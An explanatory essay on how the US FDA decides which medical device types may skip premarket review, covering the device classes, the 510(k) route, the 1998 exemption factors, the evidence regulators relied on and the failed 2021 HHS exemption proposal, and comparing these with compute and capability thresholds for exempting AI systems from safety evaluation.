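# What exemptions in medical device regulation suggest about exempting AI systems from safety evaluation

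## What does it mean to exempt a device or an AI system from review?

In medical device regulation, an exemption allows a type of product to be sold without premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before it goes on sale. Manual stethoscopes and bedpans, for example, are exempt in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has exempted thousands of product types, mostly because its staff judged them to be low-risk or well understood. It later reversed a few of these exemptions.

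Some laws and company policies similarly exempt an AI system from safety testing if its developer trained it with little computing power or if its abilities seem limited. These rules are too new to be judged on decades of outcomes, but device exemptions have a record going back to 1976. That record includes exemptions that caused no visible trouble and others that the FDA withdrew after people were hurt.

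### The three classes of device

Congress created the present US system with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. In law a device is, roughly, any instrument, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and that does not work mainly by chemical action in the body (a product that does is a drug). The FDA regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023). It sorts them into about 1,700 types, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*, and its decision about a type applies to every product of that type. A new bedpan, for example, is covered by the decision FDA staff made about all bedpans, perhaps decades ago.

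Each type of device belongs to class I, II or III. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, the class depends on how much control the type needs for "reasonable assurance" of its safety and effectiveness. That depends mostly, but not entirely, on risk, as explained below for class III.

Class I holds the simplest products, such as elastic bandages. Their makers are subject only to general controls, which apply to nearly all devices. They must register their factories with the FDA and list what they produce there, label the product truthfully and with adequate directions, follow good manufacturing practice, keep records, and report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death, injury or malfunction. Under general controls, the FDA can also ban a device, make the manufacturer warn doctors and patients about it, or order a repair, replacement or refund, according to the agency's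 *General Controls for Medical Devices*.

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, is a class II device. General controls are not enough for it, so the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements it writes for that type of device. They may include a performance standard, a specific warning on the label, a patient registry, or surveillance after the product goes on sale. The FDA can use special controls only when it knows enough about the device to say what they should require.

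A pacemaker belongs to class III, so its maker needs premarket approval. The maker has to submit scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA inspects the factory. A new device with no counterpart already on the market also goes into class III automatically, whatever its risk, so a product that nobody yet understands gets the heaviest review by default. The device stays in class III until the maker persuades the FDA, with information about the device, that a lower class would do.

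Most class II devices, and a few in class I, take a lighter route called the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. At least 90 days before selling the device, the maker sends the FDA a submission showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. They must also share the same technology, or the maker must show that the differences raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) cites a study of the decade to 2017, which found that each year the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices by 510(k) and gave full premarket approval to an average of 31.

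In a premarket approval, FDA staff decide whether a device is safe and effective. In a 510(k), they decide only whether it is as safe and effective as an older device, which may never have been thoroughly tested. Sarata recounts that in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, concluded that devices on the 510(k) route were not getting a thorough evaluation. An exemption from the 510(k) therefore removes a check whose worth people already dispute. Little may be lost by removing it, but it may also be that neither the exempt product nor any of the older products it is based on was ever seriously tested.

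Most class I devices are exempt from review, although estimates of the share vary. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) counts by product code, the three-letter label that the FDA gives to each subtype within a device type. It puts about 41% of codes in class I, 56% in class II and 2% in class III. Roughly 90% of the class I codes are exempt, so some 37% of all codes skip review through class I alone, and a number of class II codes are also exempt. *FDA Medical Device Product Codes* (Chen, 2026) found 34% in class I, 51% in class II and 7.5% in class III, out of 7,075 codes. One FDA page gives the exempt share of class I as 74%, and another gives 95%. The figures probably differ because they come from different dates and count different things.

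### Three ways around review

A product can reach patients without premarket review because the FDA has exempted its type, the law does not count it as a device, or the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirement. People loosely call all three exemptions, but the duties that still apply are very different in each case.

The FDA can exempt a type of device only if it concludes that a 510(k) is unnecessary for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Its criteria for deciding this have changed over the years. The FDA still grants exemptions regularly, and the latest entry in its *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*, dated October 6, 2026, covers 14 product codes for certain toxicology tests.

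The 510(k) is legally one of the general controls. An exemption removes only that control, unless the regulation for the device type expressly lifts another (some types are also exempt from the manufacturing rules). The maker of an exempt stethoscope still has to register, list the product, label it honestly and report injuries. In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), a notice withdrawing a batch of proposed exemptions, the FDA explained that it judges review unnecessary partly because of the assurance that the remaining controls provide.

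Exemptions also have limits. They cover only products with the "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of their type, so a maker who gives an exempt device a new use or technology may have to file a 510(k). The FDA can also exempt only part of a type. For example, optical systems that record position and movement are exempt only when intended for prescription use.

Other products are not legally devices. Miller and colleagues list five kinds of software that Congress removed from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016: software for administrative support, for healthy living, for electronic patient records, for storing or transferring device data, and for certain kinds of advice to clinicians. General controls apply to devices, so this software is subject to neither general controls nor review. For example, the maker of an app that encourages regular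 sleep does not have to register with the FDA or report injuries to it.

Products with the same purpose can fall on different sides of the boundary. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's note, software solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease is outside the definition of a device, while a physical product for the same purpose comes under the FDA's enforcement policy.

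That policy is an example of the remaining route, non-enforcement, which the FDA calls "enforcement discretion." The product may well be a device and the legal duty still exists, but the FDA announces that it does not intend to enforce it. The FDA publishes examples of such software, including programs that remind patients to take their medicines and programs that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions. Non-enforcement can cover more than a formal exemption does. NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), a leaflet for inventors, notes that it can extend to registration, listing and quality management as well as to the 510(k). Non-enforcement is also easier to reverse, since the FDA keeps the right to start enforcing if unexpected risks emerge. The leaflet advises firms to write down why they think they qualify, in case a regulator asks later.

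The three routes differ in who finds out when something goes wrong. The maker of an exempt stethoscope must legally tell the FDA if the device injures someone, but the FDA may hear of an injury from a sleep app only if a user complains. A regulator that gives up general controls along with review therefore loses much of its ability to learn that the decision was a mistake.

### Evaluations and thresholds for AI systems

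A safety evaluation of an AI system is a test, run by its developer or someone else, for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network unaided, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Such tests often come before release, which makes them the closest thing AI has to premarket review, although often no regulator has the power to block a release.

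Two kinds of cutoff can determine which systems skip these tests. One is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training below which a rule does not apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and for the largest models the total has more than twenty digits. A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the hardware and the planned length of the run. The obvious worry is that this estimate does not depend on anything the model does.

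A capability threshold is a level of measured or expected ability below which a rule or safeguard does not apply. It relates more directly to what people fear. But someone has to measure or predict a system's ability to know whether it falls below the threshold, so a capability threshold cannot exempt a system from all scrutiny. Developers usually make such predictions by pointing to a similar older model that turned out to be harmless. This is roughly what a 510(k) applicant does with a predicate, and it depends in the same way on how well anyone examined the older model.

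Lawmakers can write either kind of threshold to work like an exempt device type or like the limit of a legal definition. In the first case, the law still covers a system below the threshold and lifts only the duty to evaluate it, so its developer might still have to register it or report incidents. In the second, the law doesn't cover systems below the threshold at all, so nothing like general controls applies to them unless another law imposes it.

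### The two errors

Granting an exemption may excuse something dangerous from review, while refusing one may mean spending effort on something harmless. Sarata describes the same tension for devices: if development costs too much, firms may drop a product and patients never get its benefits, but if oversight is too weak, unsafe products reach patients.

The harm from needless review is harder to see than the harm from too little review. A faulty device injures a patient and often leads to a report, whereas people who went without a useful device seldom know it. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which reported an average cost of $24 million for the 510(k) route, with a delay of ten months, and $75 million for premarket approval. These figures are probably high, since firms have some reason to make regulation look expensive, but even a much smaller cost would be excessive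 for reviewing a low-risk device such as a bedpan.

Review also takes up reviewers' time. Miller and colleagues want outside organisations to take over more of the simpler 510(k)s so that FDA staff have time for complex products. If they are right that staff are stretched, the two errors are connected, because time spent reviewing harmless products makes it more likely that a dangerous one gets through.

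Reviewing a group of products is worthwhile, roughly, when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a product in the group is dangerous, *d* is the chance that review would catch the danger, *H* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of a review. If one product in a thousand is dangerous and review catches half of those, a $100,000 review is worthwhile only when each dangerous product it stops would have done more than $200 million of harm. It is easy to imagine a pacemaker implanted in thousands of people doing that much harm, but hard to imagine a bedpan doing so.

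If review is unlikely to catch the danger (a low *d*), skipping it adds little risk, however dangerous the product is. *H* is smaller if, after the exemption, makers must report injuries and the regulator can act on the reports, because a bad product then does less damage before someone stops it.

Bedpans have been in ordinary use for so long that the FDA has a fair idea of how likely they are to be dangerous, whether current tests would reveal the danger, how far the harm would spread before anyone noticed, and what other duties would still bind the manufacturer. People disagree about all four for an AI system below some threshold. What would we need to know about a group of AI systems to exempt it from evaluation?

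## How did US regulators decide which devices could skip review?

Since 1976, the FDA has been deciding which types of device can skip review. For the first two decades, it mostly did so one type at a time. In 1997, Congress made exemption the default for class I devices and told the agency to publish a list of class II types to exempt. It ordered another class II list in 2016. FDA staff had about two months to produce the first class II list and the criteria behind it. The agency was still citing those criteria more than twenty years later.

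### One regulation at a time

Under the 1976 amendments, the FDA decided on exemptions as it sorted devices into classes, following a procedure now in the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*. A panel of outside experts, joined by nonvoting consumer and industry representatives, recommended a class for each type of device. If the panel recommended class I, it also had to advise whether to waive the requirements to register and file 510(k)s, to keep records and report injuries, or to follow the manufacturing rules. The FDA made the final decision and had to publish its reasons whenever it waived a requirement for a type of device.

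The FDA could put a device in class I even when it knew too little to say whether general controls were enough, provided that the device did not support life, was not important for preventing ill health and posed no unreasonable risk. Being in class I therefore did not always mean that anyone had shown a device to be safe, and the class included both well-understood devices and obscure ones with apparently little at stake.

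### Class I: exempt unless "reserved"

The FDA Modernization Act, signed on November 21, 1997, made exemption the default for class I devices. From February 19, 1998, a class I device needed a 510(k) only if its intended use was "of substantial importance in preventing impairment of human health" or if it presented "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury." The FDA calls these the reserved criteria, and a class I device type that meets either one is "reserved," meaning it stays under review. Both phrases also appear in the definition of class III, so a class I type is reserved if it shares a trait with the most heavily regulated devices.

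In *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification and Reserved Devices; Class I* (1998), FDA staff applied the test to all of class I. They drew on adverse-event reports, recalls and their experience of reviewing 510(k)s, and paid particular attention to types whose technology or uses were changing quickly. They listed 53 types as reserved, including surgeon's gloves, mechanical wheelchairs and chlamydia tests. Some were reserved only in part. A liquid bandage was exempt as a skin protectant but reserved when used on burns and open wounds, where it helps to prevent infection. A hot or cold pack was reserved only if its maker recommended it for infants.

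The FDA reversed some of these judgments in April 2017. In *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2017), it applied the same two criteria and exempted patient lubricants, protective restraints and several other device types that it had reserved in 1998. Since the criteria had not changed, the reversals presumably came from nineteen more years of experience with the products, or from a greater willingness to accept the risk.

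### The 62 types and the four factors

For class II, the 1997 law gave the FDA 60 days to list the device types that did not need a 510(k). The listed types became exempt on the day of publication, and the public could comment only afterward. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998), published on January 21, listed 62 types, including powered hospital beds, wheeled stretchers, heating pads, mercury thermometers, bedwetting alarms, refrigerators for storing blood, and laboratory reagents for salmonella and cholera. The FDA expected the exemptions to spare manufacturers the paperwork and free its own staff for more significant public health issues.

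In the same notice the FDA described four factors that its staff had considered. It repeated them a month later in guidance for people who wanted further exemptions, the FDA's *Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998):

1. The device has no "significant history of false or misleading claims" and no such history of "risks associated with inherent characteristics of the device," such as its design or materials. This guards against exempting a type with a known bad record. False claims count because a 510(k) lets FDA staff see what a maker plans to promise before patients do. The part about risk is narrower than it may sound, since it concerns dangers that come from the device itself. Staff weigh how frequent, persistent and serious those dangers are, and what causes them.

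2. The characteristics that the device needs for "safe and effective performance are well established." This guards against ignorance. The maker of an exempt heating pad has no reviewer to point out a mistake, so it has to be common knowledge how hot a pad can safely get.

3. Changes that could affect safety will either "be readily detectable by users" before they cause harm, or not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment. This guards against a later version that is worse in a way nobody notices. The FDA's example is a laboratory reagent that staff routinely test on one sample known to be positive and another known to be negative. If a batch is bad, the laboratory finds out before it reports a patient's result. A harmful change is acceptable under this factor if users would see it in time, and a hidden change is acceptable if it does little harm.

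4. Changes to the device are unlikely to alter its class. This guards against drift, in which a type develops so far that the original judgment no longer fits it.

Half of this list is about products that do not exist yet. An exemption covers future devices of the type, including those from firms not yet founded, so FDA staff have to predict how the type will change as well as judge what it is like now. That prediction is easier for a stretcher than for a technology that changes every year.

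The factors leave a lot to judgment. The FDA set no numerical threshold for a "significant" history or a "material" increase in risk, and it did not say how to weigh the factors against each other. Two careful reviewers could follow the guidance correctly and still disagree about the same device.

### Limits on exemption

The FDA did not rely on its predictions alone. In November 1998 it wrote the 62 exemptions into its regulations, in a final rule with the same title as the January notice, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998). There it explained that it "cannot predict all possible different intended uses or changes in fundamental scientific technologies." The limits on exemption therefore still require a 510(k) in any of these cases:

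- Its intended use differs from that of the devices of its type already legally on sale. It might have a new medical purpose, or the maker might want to sell to lay people something that only health professionals had used.
- It works by a different fundamental technology. The FDA's example is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser beam instead of a sharpened metal blade. Another is a test that finds an infection by its DNA instead of by growing a culture.
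- It is a laboratory test for one of a list of high-stakes uses. These include detecting cancer or genetic disorders, tracking markers of life-threatening diseases such as AIDS and tuberculosis, assessing the risk of heart disease, managing diabetes, and testing at the patient's bedside.

The list of tests is long because tests rarely injure patients through physical contact. The harm comes when a wrong result leads a doctor to treat the wrong disease or leave the patient's actual disease untreated.

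One commenter called the limits unnecessary, confusing and hard to apply. The FDA disagreed. In reply to a different commenter, it said that a recommended use it has not cleared before counts as a new intended use and needs a 510(k), while a minor variation does not. Extending a device to patients with a similar diagnosis, outlook and risk of complications would ordinarily be minor. The difficulty is in deciding what is similar enough, and the manufacturer makes that decision first. A firm that concludes its product is within the limits files nothing, so the FDA may never learn that the question arose.

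In 1998 the FDA also changed the baseline for these comparisons. Until then, makers had to compare a new product with a device sold before May 28, 1976, or with an older device to which the FDA had found it equivalent. Now they can use any legally marketed device of the type. This is more practical, but each newly cleared device can then serve as the baseline for later ones.

The 1998 comments also exposed mistakes. The FDA conceded that three of the 62 types should not have been on the list: reagents for detecting rabies, and tests for haemoglobin and for ceruloplasmin, a protein that carries copper in the blood. The limits on the exemption excluded every use for which firms sold these products. The FDA left the three types on the list until it could change the rule, but told makers to keep submitting 510(k)s.

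### Partial exemptions

Regulators applying the factors sometimes exempt only some products within a type. For example, the 1998 exemption for biofeedback devices covers only battery-powered ones that are available on prescription and meant for relaxation training and muscle re-education. Biofeedback devices show patients a signal from their own body, such as muscle tension, so they can learn to control it. All those outside the exemption still need a 510(k).

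Later partial exemptions use other criteria. An ataxiagraph, which measures how much a standing patient sways, is exempt if it reports the measurement without interpreting it. Some drug tests are exempt if the label restricts them to employment and insurance testing. The FDA's class II list of July 2017, *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification*, exempts a tympanometer, which tests how the eardrum moves, if it complies with a named technical standard. The FDA gave the exempt tympanometers a new product code to distinguish them from the rest.

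The FDA made a more unusual exemption for tests that consumers buy to learn about their genetic risk of disease. Under *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2018), each company had to take its testing system through review once and could then add tests without a new 510(k). A professional organisation objected that a single review could not establish the validity of tests the company had not yet developed, and that customers would assume the FDA had checked every test.

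The FDA replied that its special controls would still apply to every added test. Companies have to show at least 99% accuracy for each genetic variant they report, and at least 90% of the people in a study have to understand each key point about the test and its results. The FDA also excluded some uses from this type, including prenatal testing and cancer tests that might lead to risky treatment. It argued that a company that has met the accuracy requirement once has shown it can do so again for similar tests.

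That argument is fairly convincing for laboratory technique, since a company would probably use much the same methods for its next test. It is less convincing on the objector's other concern, whether a variant predicts a disease, because good evidence that one variant does so does not show that another does. On that question, the FDA was depending on companies to keep following the special controls without a reviewer checking in advance.

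Congress has also narrowed exemptions itself. In 2002 it told the FDA to identify exempt single-use devices that should need a 510(k) when a company cleans them for reuse. Under the U.S. Code, the company must submit data showing that cleaning and sterilisation work and that the device still performs properly. The same device remains exempt when sold new.

### Petitions and the 180-day default

Since January 1998, any interested party has been able to petition the FDA to exempt a class II device type, and a company that makes AI for radiology has done so. The petitioner must address the four factors. FDA staff then publish a notice, invite comments, review adverse-event reports and recalls for the type, and consult an advisory panel if needed. The comment period was originally 30 days and is now 60.

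If the FDA does not respond to a petition within 180 days of receiving it, the petition is legally treated as granted. The FDA has up to 120 days after publishing its notice to publish a final decision, but it gets all of that time only if it publishes the notice within 60 days of receiving the petition. The comment period takes up 60 of those 120 days. If the petitioner adds new information, the 180-day clock generally restarts.

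The default protects petitioners if the FDA never answers, but it also means the FDA could exempt a device type through inattention, without ever finding that review was unnecessary. Congress chose the opposite default for wholly new devices, which stay in class III if nobody acts.

### The Cures Act and the list of 2017

Before Congress returned to the subject, the FDA had promised to look for more device types to exempt, in connection with the 2012 renewal of the fees that companies pay for device reviews. The resulting guidance, *Intent to Exempt Certain Unclassified, Class II, and Class I Reserved Medical* (2015), named dozens of types, including surgical lamps, menstrual cups and teething rings, as "sufficiently well understood" to do without a 510(k). The FDA said it would not enforce the requirement for these types while it prepared formal exemptions, so review of many of them had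 in practice ended by the summer of 2015.

The 21st Century Cures Act, signed on December 13, 2016, made such searches a recurring duty for the FDA. The agency had 120 days to publish a list of class I device types that no longer needed a 510(k). For class II, it had 90 days to propose a list and 210 days to finalize it, with at least 60 days for comments. It then had to publish new lists at least every five years, although the wording "as the Secretary determines appropriate" gives it some discretion.

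The FDA published its final class II list on July 11, 2017. It contained 1,003 device types, according to *FDA Finalizes List of 1,003 Class II Device Types Exempt From 510(k)* (Brennan, 2017). The 1998 list contained 62, but the two numbers probably count different things. The 1998 list had one line for each classification regulation, while the 2017 list had one for each product code, and surgical lamps alone accounted for 11 codes. The list grew substantially, but by much less than the sixteenfold difference between the two totals.

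Public comment had little effect this time. Hunt (2017) pointed out in *FDA Finalizes List of Class II Devices for 510(k) Exemption* that the final list was the same in substance as the one the FDA had proposed in March. This may be because the proposal was sound or because few people wanted to argue about a thousand mostly obscure products.

The class II list contained clerical errors. The FDA had filed a compression legging under the regulation for carbon dioxide gas analysers, and corrected this only in December 2019 (FDA, 2019). The class I list included several products that were already exempt. In 2001, the FDA had also had to correct a document that mistakenly added exemptions to 12 device types. These errors may not have hurt anyone, but they suggest that staff do not check every line closely when they exempt products in bulk.

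The FDA has kept adding exempt device types since then. It exempted five more class II types in July 2020 (RAPS, *FDA exempts additional Class II devices from 510(k) requirements*). Its parent department proposed another batch in January 2021 (HHS, 2021), but the proposal failed. In February 2026, the FDA proposed another class II list under the Cures Act (FDA, 2026).

### An example: obstetric forceps

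The 2017 list included obstetric forceps, the curved metal blades a doctor uses to grip a baby's head and guide it out during a difficult birth. They are a useful test of the factors because they can clearly hurt people. The FDA published only their regulation number, name and product code, so any account of its staff's reasoning is a reconstruction.

Forceps can injure both mother and child, but many of these injuries depend on where the doctor places the blades and how hard they pull. The factor about history concerns risks inherent in the device, so those injuries need not rule out an exemption. A 510(k) would do little to prevent them, since it does not cover the doctor's technique. Misleading claims are also less of a worry than with a consumer product, because the buyers are hospitals and obstetricians.

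The characteristics that matter for safe performance are well established, since doctors have used forceps for centuries and know what shape, stiffness and smoothness they need. An obstetrician would notice most changes for the worse before using the instrument, for example by seeing a rough edge or feeling a loose joint. A flaw inside the metal is a more serious concern, because the user might not notice it until the blade failed. FDA staff could answer that surgical steel is a familiar material and that the manufacturing rules still apply, but that answer depends on manufacturers following the rules. An ordinary change to a pair of forceps seems unlikely to put it in class III.

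The limits cover less ordinary changes. A maker who wanted to sell forceps to families for home births would need a 510(k), because lay use would replace professional use. A maker whose forceps measured the force on the baby's head and adjusted the grip by motor would probably need one too, since that is arguably a different fundamental technology. The list of high-stakes laboratory tests doesn't apply to forceps.

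A class I device stays under review if its use is "of substantial importance in preventing impairment of human health," however well understood the device is. Delivering a baby safely surely meets that criterion, so forceps might well have stayed under review if they had been in class I. But they are in class II, and the four factors for exempting class II devices don't include that criterion. The FDA could therefore exempt forceps, although in 1998 it had kept surgeon's gloves, a class I device, under review.

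## What evidence did regulators rely on, and how good was it?

When FDA staff decide whether a type of device can skip review, they draw on reports of injuries and malfunctions, recalls, advice from outside panels, public comments and their own experience of reviewing earlier products. They need to know how much more harm the type would do without review, but almost all of their evidence comes from years when the agency was reviewing devices of that type.

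### Where the evidence comes from

Rules the FDA issued in 1984 first required manufacturers to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions. A 1990 law extended reporting to hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Proposed Reclassification and Exemption From Premarket Notification* (1995). These facilities must report deaths to the FDA, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which must then report them to the FDA. The law did not require doctors' offices to report.

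Recalls are rarer than reports but usually more informative, because a firm rarely pulls a product without first finding something wrong with it.

In the early years, the FDA exempted device types mainly when its advisory panels recommended it. Panel members know how doctors use a device, but they do not always have the data. According to Rogers, daily-wear soft contact lenses took about ten years to move from class III to class II, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

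Public comments can contain facts that FDA staff have missed, but many come from people with a stake in the outcome. In April 2026, AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, supported most of the exemptions the FDA had proposed that February and asked for many more. But it objected to exempting compression sleeves, which squeeze the limbs to prevent blood clots, and cited reports of bruising and nerve damage. It also pointed out that the exemption would cover foot sleeves only at pressures up to 120 mm of mercury, while feet often need 130 or more. Anyone can check the point about pressure, but AdvaMed's warning that low-quality products would flood the market and disadvantage US manufacturers is harder to weigh, since some of its members presumably sell the sleeves already.

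The remaining evidence is the staff's own experience. In its February proposal, the FDA (2026) said it relied partly on "past experience and relevant reports or studies on device performance." For example, it proposed exempting the uterine tenaculum, a clamp that holds the cervix, but only if it is operated by hand, because powered versions are more complex and carry additional risks. Reviewers can reach that conclusion without counting injuries. Their experience is probably the best evidence the FDA has, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

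### The Device Priority Model

In 1989 the FDA created a scoring system, the Device Priority Model, to help it decide which devices most needed its attention. Staff rated each device high (100 points), medium (50) or low (0) on six factors, multiplied the points by fixed weights and added the results. The weights were 0.38 for the frequency of deaths, 0.30 for serious injuries, 0.12 for less serious injuries, 0.08 for frequency of use, 0.08 for health benefit and 0.04 for effectiveness.

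Deaths and injuries raised the score, while wide use, benefit and effectiveness lowered it. The FDA explained that if two devices cause the same number of deaths and injuries each year, the one with the higher risk per use and the smaller benefit should get attention first.

The resulting score ranged from 0 to 100 and could be misleading. A beneficial, effective and widely used device with a medium rating for deaths and low ratings for injuries would score 19. A rarely used device with little benefit or effectiveness would score 20, even if its ratings for deaths and injuries were all low. The FDA used the score only to choose devices for closer analysis, which seems appropriate.

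In 1994 the FDA also sorted all devices into three tiers by inherent risk. The lowest tier was for devices that needed only a check of their labelling and intended use. Staff looked for a score below 30 and, over the previous three years, no reported deaths and no more than ten reported injuries. (The FDA linked the first two conditions with "and/or," so it is unclear whether a device had to meet both.) The FDA drew its next round of exemptions from this tier. In February 1996 it announced that it had exempted 122 device types, including therapeutic massagers, and had moved 111 of them from class II to class I to do so (FDA, 1996).

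The FDA reasoned that it had never written performance standards for these class II devices, so general controls alone must have kept them safe. This is a decent argument for moving them to class I. It is a weaker argument for exempting them from the 510(k), because the 510(k) is itself a general control and was in force while the devices were in safe use.

Rogers, who studied what happened to these devices afterwards, could not recompute the FDA's scores. He writes that the exact cutoffs and some of the inputs were not public. The FDA had in fact published the weights and the cutoff of 30, but not the ranges that made a number of deaths "high" or "medium." Rogers therefore built a substitute from the average number of reports per year:

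Proxy score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries

Here is the formula applied to two invented device types:

| Device type | Deaths | Serious injuries | Less serious injuries | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated blanket | 1 | 10 | 50 | 0.38 + 3.00 + 6.00 = 9.38 |
| Biopsy clamp | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1.90 + 1.20 + 1.20 = 4.30 |

The blanket scores more than twice as high, although the clamp has five times as many deaths. In this formula, one death counts about as much as three minor injuries, so enough minor injuries can outweigh everything else. That could not happen in the FDA's model, where less serious injuries added at most 12 points.

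The proxy also leaves out how often people use each device. If people used the blanket ten million times a year and the clamp ten thousand times, the clamp would be 5,000 times as deadly per use. Even the FDA's model would have captured little of this difference, because frequency of use could change a score by at most 8 points. None of this matters much for Rogers's purpose of finding comparison devices with similar records. In his data, device types with many deaths also tend to have many injuries, so reversals like this one are probably uncommon.

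### Why MAUDE counts are not rates

The FDA publishes reports of suspected device problems in an online database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Patients and clinicians can add reports voluntarily. Anyone can search by product code and count the reports from the last ten years, so it is easy to mistake the count for a measure of danger.

The main problem is that MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so ten reports might come from a thousand uses or from ten million. Nobody knows what share of problems people report, either. A nurse whose infusion pump stops may fetch another one without reporting the failure. Some reports never reached the public database, as was later discovered with surgical staplers.

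Reports can also be filed without anyone confirming that the device caused the harm. One report filed under examination gloves describes a third-degree burn that a user suffered while pouring boiling nitric acid into a beaker, but nothing in it suggests that the gloves were at fault. The person filing a report chooses its category, so a death may be filed under "other."

Wrong readings are especially likely to go unreported. A tonometer measures pressure inside the eye, and a high reading can be a sign of glaucoma. If the tonometer reads too low, the patient goes untreated and may lose some sight years later, when nobody is likely to suspect the tonometer. The same is true of heart monitors, brain monitors and most diagnostic software. For such devices, a lack of MAUDE reports is weak evidence that they are safe and almost no evidence that they work.

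### The proposal of January 2021

On January 15, 2021, five days before the first Trump administration ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, exempted seven types of medical glove from the 510(k) with immediate effect. It also proposed exempting 83 class II device types and one type that the FDA had never classified. Its evidence was a count of MAUDE reports.

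HHS had a reasonable case for looking at the question. It calculated that even if companies had exaggerated the cost of a 510(k) tenfold in the survey that Rogers cites, each 510(k) would still involve $2.4 million of FDA-related spending, including about $400,000 on the clearance process itself. HHS argued that such costs keep new firms out, that established firms have an interest in preserving them, and that the costs are unjustified unless review makes products safer or more effective.

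The pandemic also seemed to offer evidence about how safe devices are without review. From March 2020, the FDA relaxed 510(k) requirements for many devices to relieve shortages, so HHS could compare reports from before and after the change. That comparison is much more relevant to exemptions than a record built up entirely under review.

HHS staff began with thirteen of the FDA policies that had relaxed the rules. They identified 184 device types that would normally need a 510(k) and counted the MAUDE reports for each from November 2010 to November 2020. They excluded 74 types with 120 or more reports. Of the other 110, they dropped 19 with a reported death, which left the seven gloves and the 84 types in the proposal.

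Thirty-four of those 84 had no reports. HHS chose the other 50 only because none of their reports was filed as a death. One of the 50 had 73 reports, including 52 injuries and 13 malfunctions. HHS listed it as an implanted catheter, although the regulation number beside it is for MRI equipment.

The list included ventilators for home use, parts for heart-lung machines, and software that looks for signs of cancer or broken bones in medical images. Covington's *HHS Publishes Notice Exempting Devices from Premarket Review* (2021) pointed out that one type, software that uses AI to guide image acquisition, had existed only since February 7, 2020. HHS counted this type, which was less than ten months old, among those with no reports in ten years.

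Most device and digital health companies that commented opposed the proposed exemptions (Mezher, 2021, *Device, digital health firms oppose HHS' proposed 510(k) exemptions*). Otsuka, which develops digital treatments, argued that companies with a genuine therapy would have to bear most of the costs anyway. Roche, also an established firm, strongly supported exempting four types of digital pathology device, arguing that their risks were well understood and that other controls would remain. Its support weakens a reply HHS might have made to the critics, that established firms were protecting their position. The Mayo Clinic supported exempting three of the four, provided that someone kept evaluating the risk. Both had a better argument than the count of reports because they drew on knowledge of a particular technology.

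Three radiology societies objected to exempting the imaging software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Groups Push HHS to Reject Proposal for Permanent De-Regulation*. They said that differences between patients, hospitals and scanners still made such software hard to oversee, and that HHS had offered no other way to ensure the software worked as intended once installed.

### Why the proposal failed

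HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, under a new administration. The change of government surely contributed to the decision, but the reasons the agencies gave hold up well on their own.

Their main objection was that HHS had relied only on MAUDE counts. It had ignored recalls, the four factors the FDA had applied since 1998, and whether the devices worked. For the fifty types it selected because they had no deaths on file, it had also ignored injuries and malfunctions. It had not considered limiting any of the exemptions, even for the home ventilators.

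The proposal also had legal and clerical problems. The law that HHS relied on allows exemptions only for class II devices, so HHS could not use it to exempt the unclassified type, an apparatus for testing balance. HHS had listed one kind of oxygenator twice, each time with the wrong product code, and some companies could not tell which devices it meant. The FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted it or even told it about the proposal, although the law requires the department to act through the FDA's commissioner.

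The comparison of reports from before and after the rules changed also had a basic flaw. For ventilators, the FDA had mostly agreed to overlook limited changes to models it had already cleared, so the 2020 reports were weak evidence of how ventilators that had never been reviewed would perform.

The gloves were a better test because the FDA had allowed some onto the market without a 510(k). But the FDA's *Medical Devices; Class I Surgeon's and Patient Examination Gloves* (2021) explained that many gloves in use had been reviewed before the pandemic, and HHS had not checked how many were new. The unreviewed gloves had been on sale for eight months at most, during a pandemic that probably made reporting harder.

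HHS's own figures support that last suspicion. The seven types of glove had 138 reports between November 2010 and the start of the emergency, or about 15 a year, but only one from then until the end of November 2020. At the earlier rate there would have been at least ten, even if demand for protective equipment had not risen sharply. People probably stopped filing reports or filed them late, since gloves are unlikely to have become ten times safer just as the FDA relaxed its checks.

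The FDA argued for reviewing gloves mainly because they protect patients and staff from infections such as HIV and hepatitis, and some protect nurses from chemotherapy drugs. Reviewers look at data on whether the gloves leak and whether the material is safe against skin. A leak too small to see could let an infection through, and probably nobody would trace the infection to the glove. So the FDA had good reason to worry about gloves even with few reports of problems, though it published no figures on how often its reviewers had caught unsafe ones.

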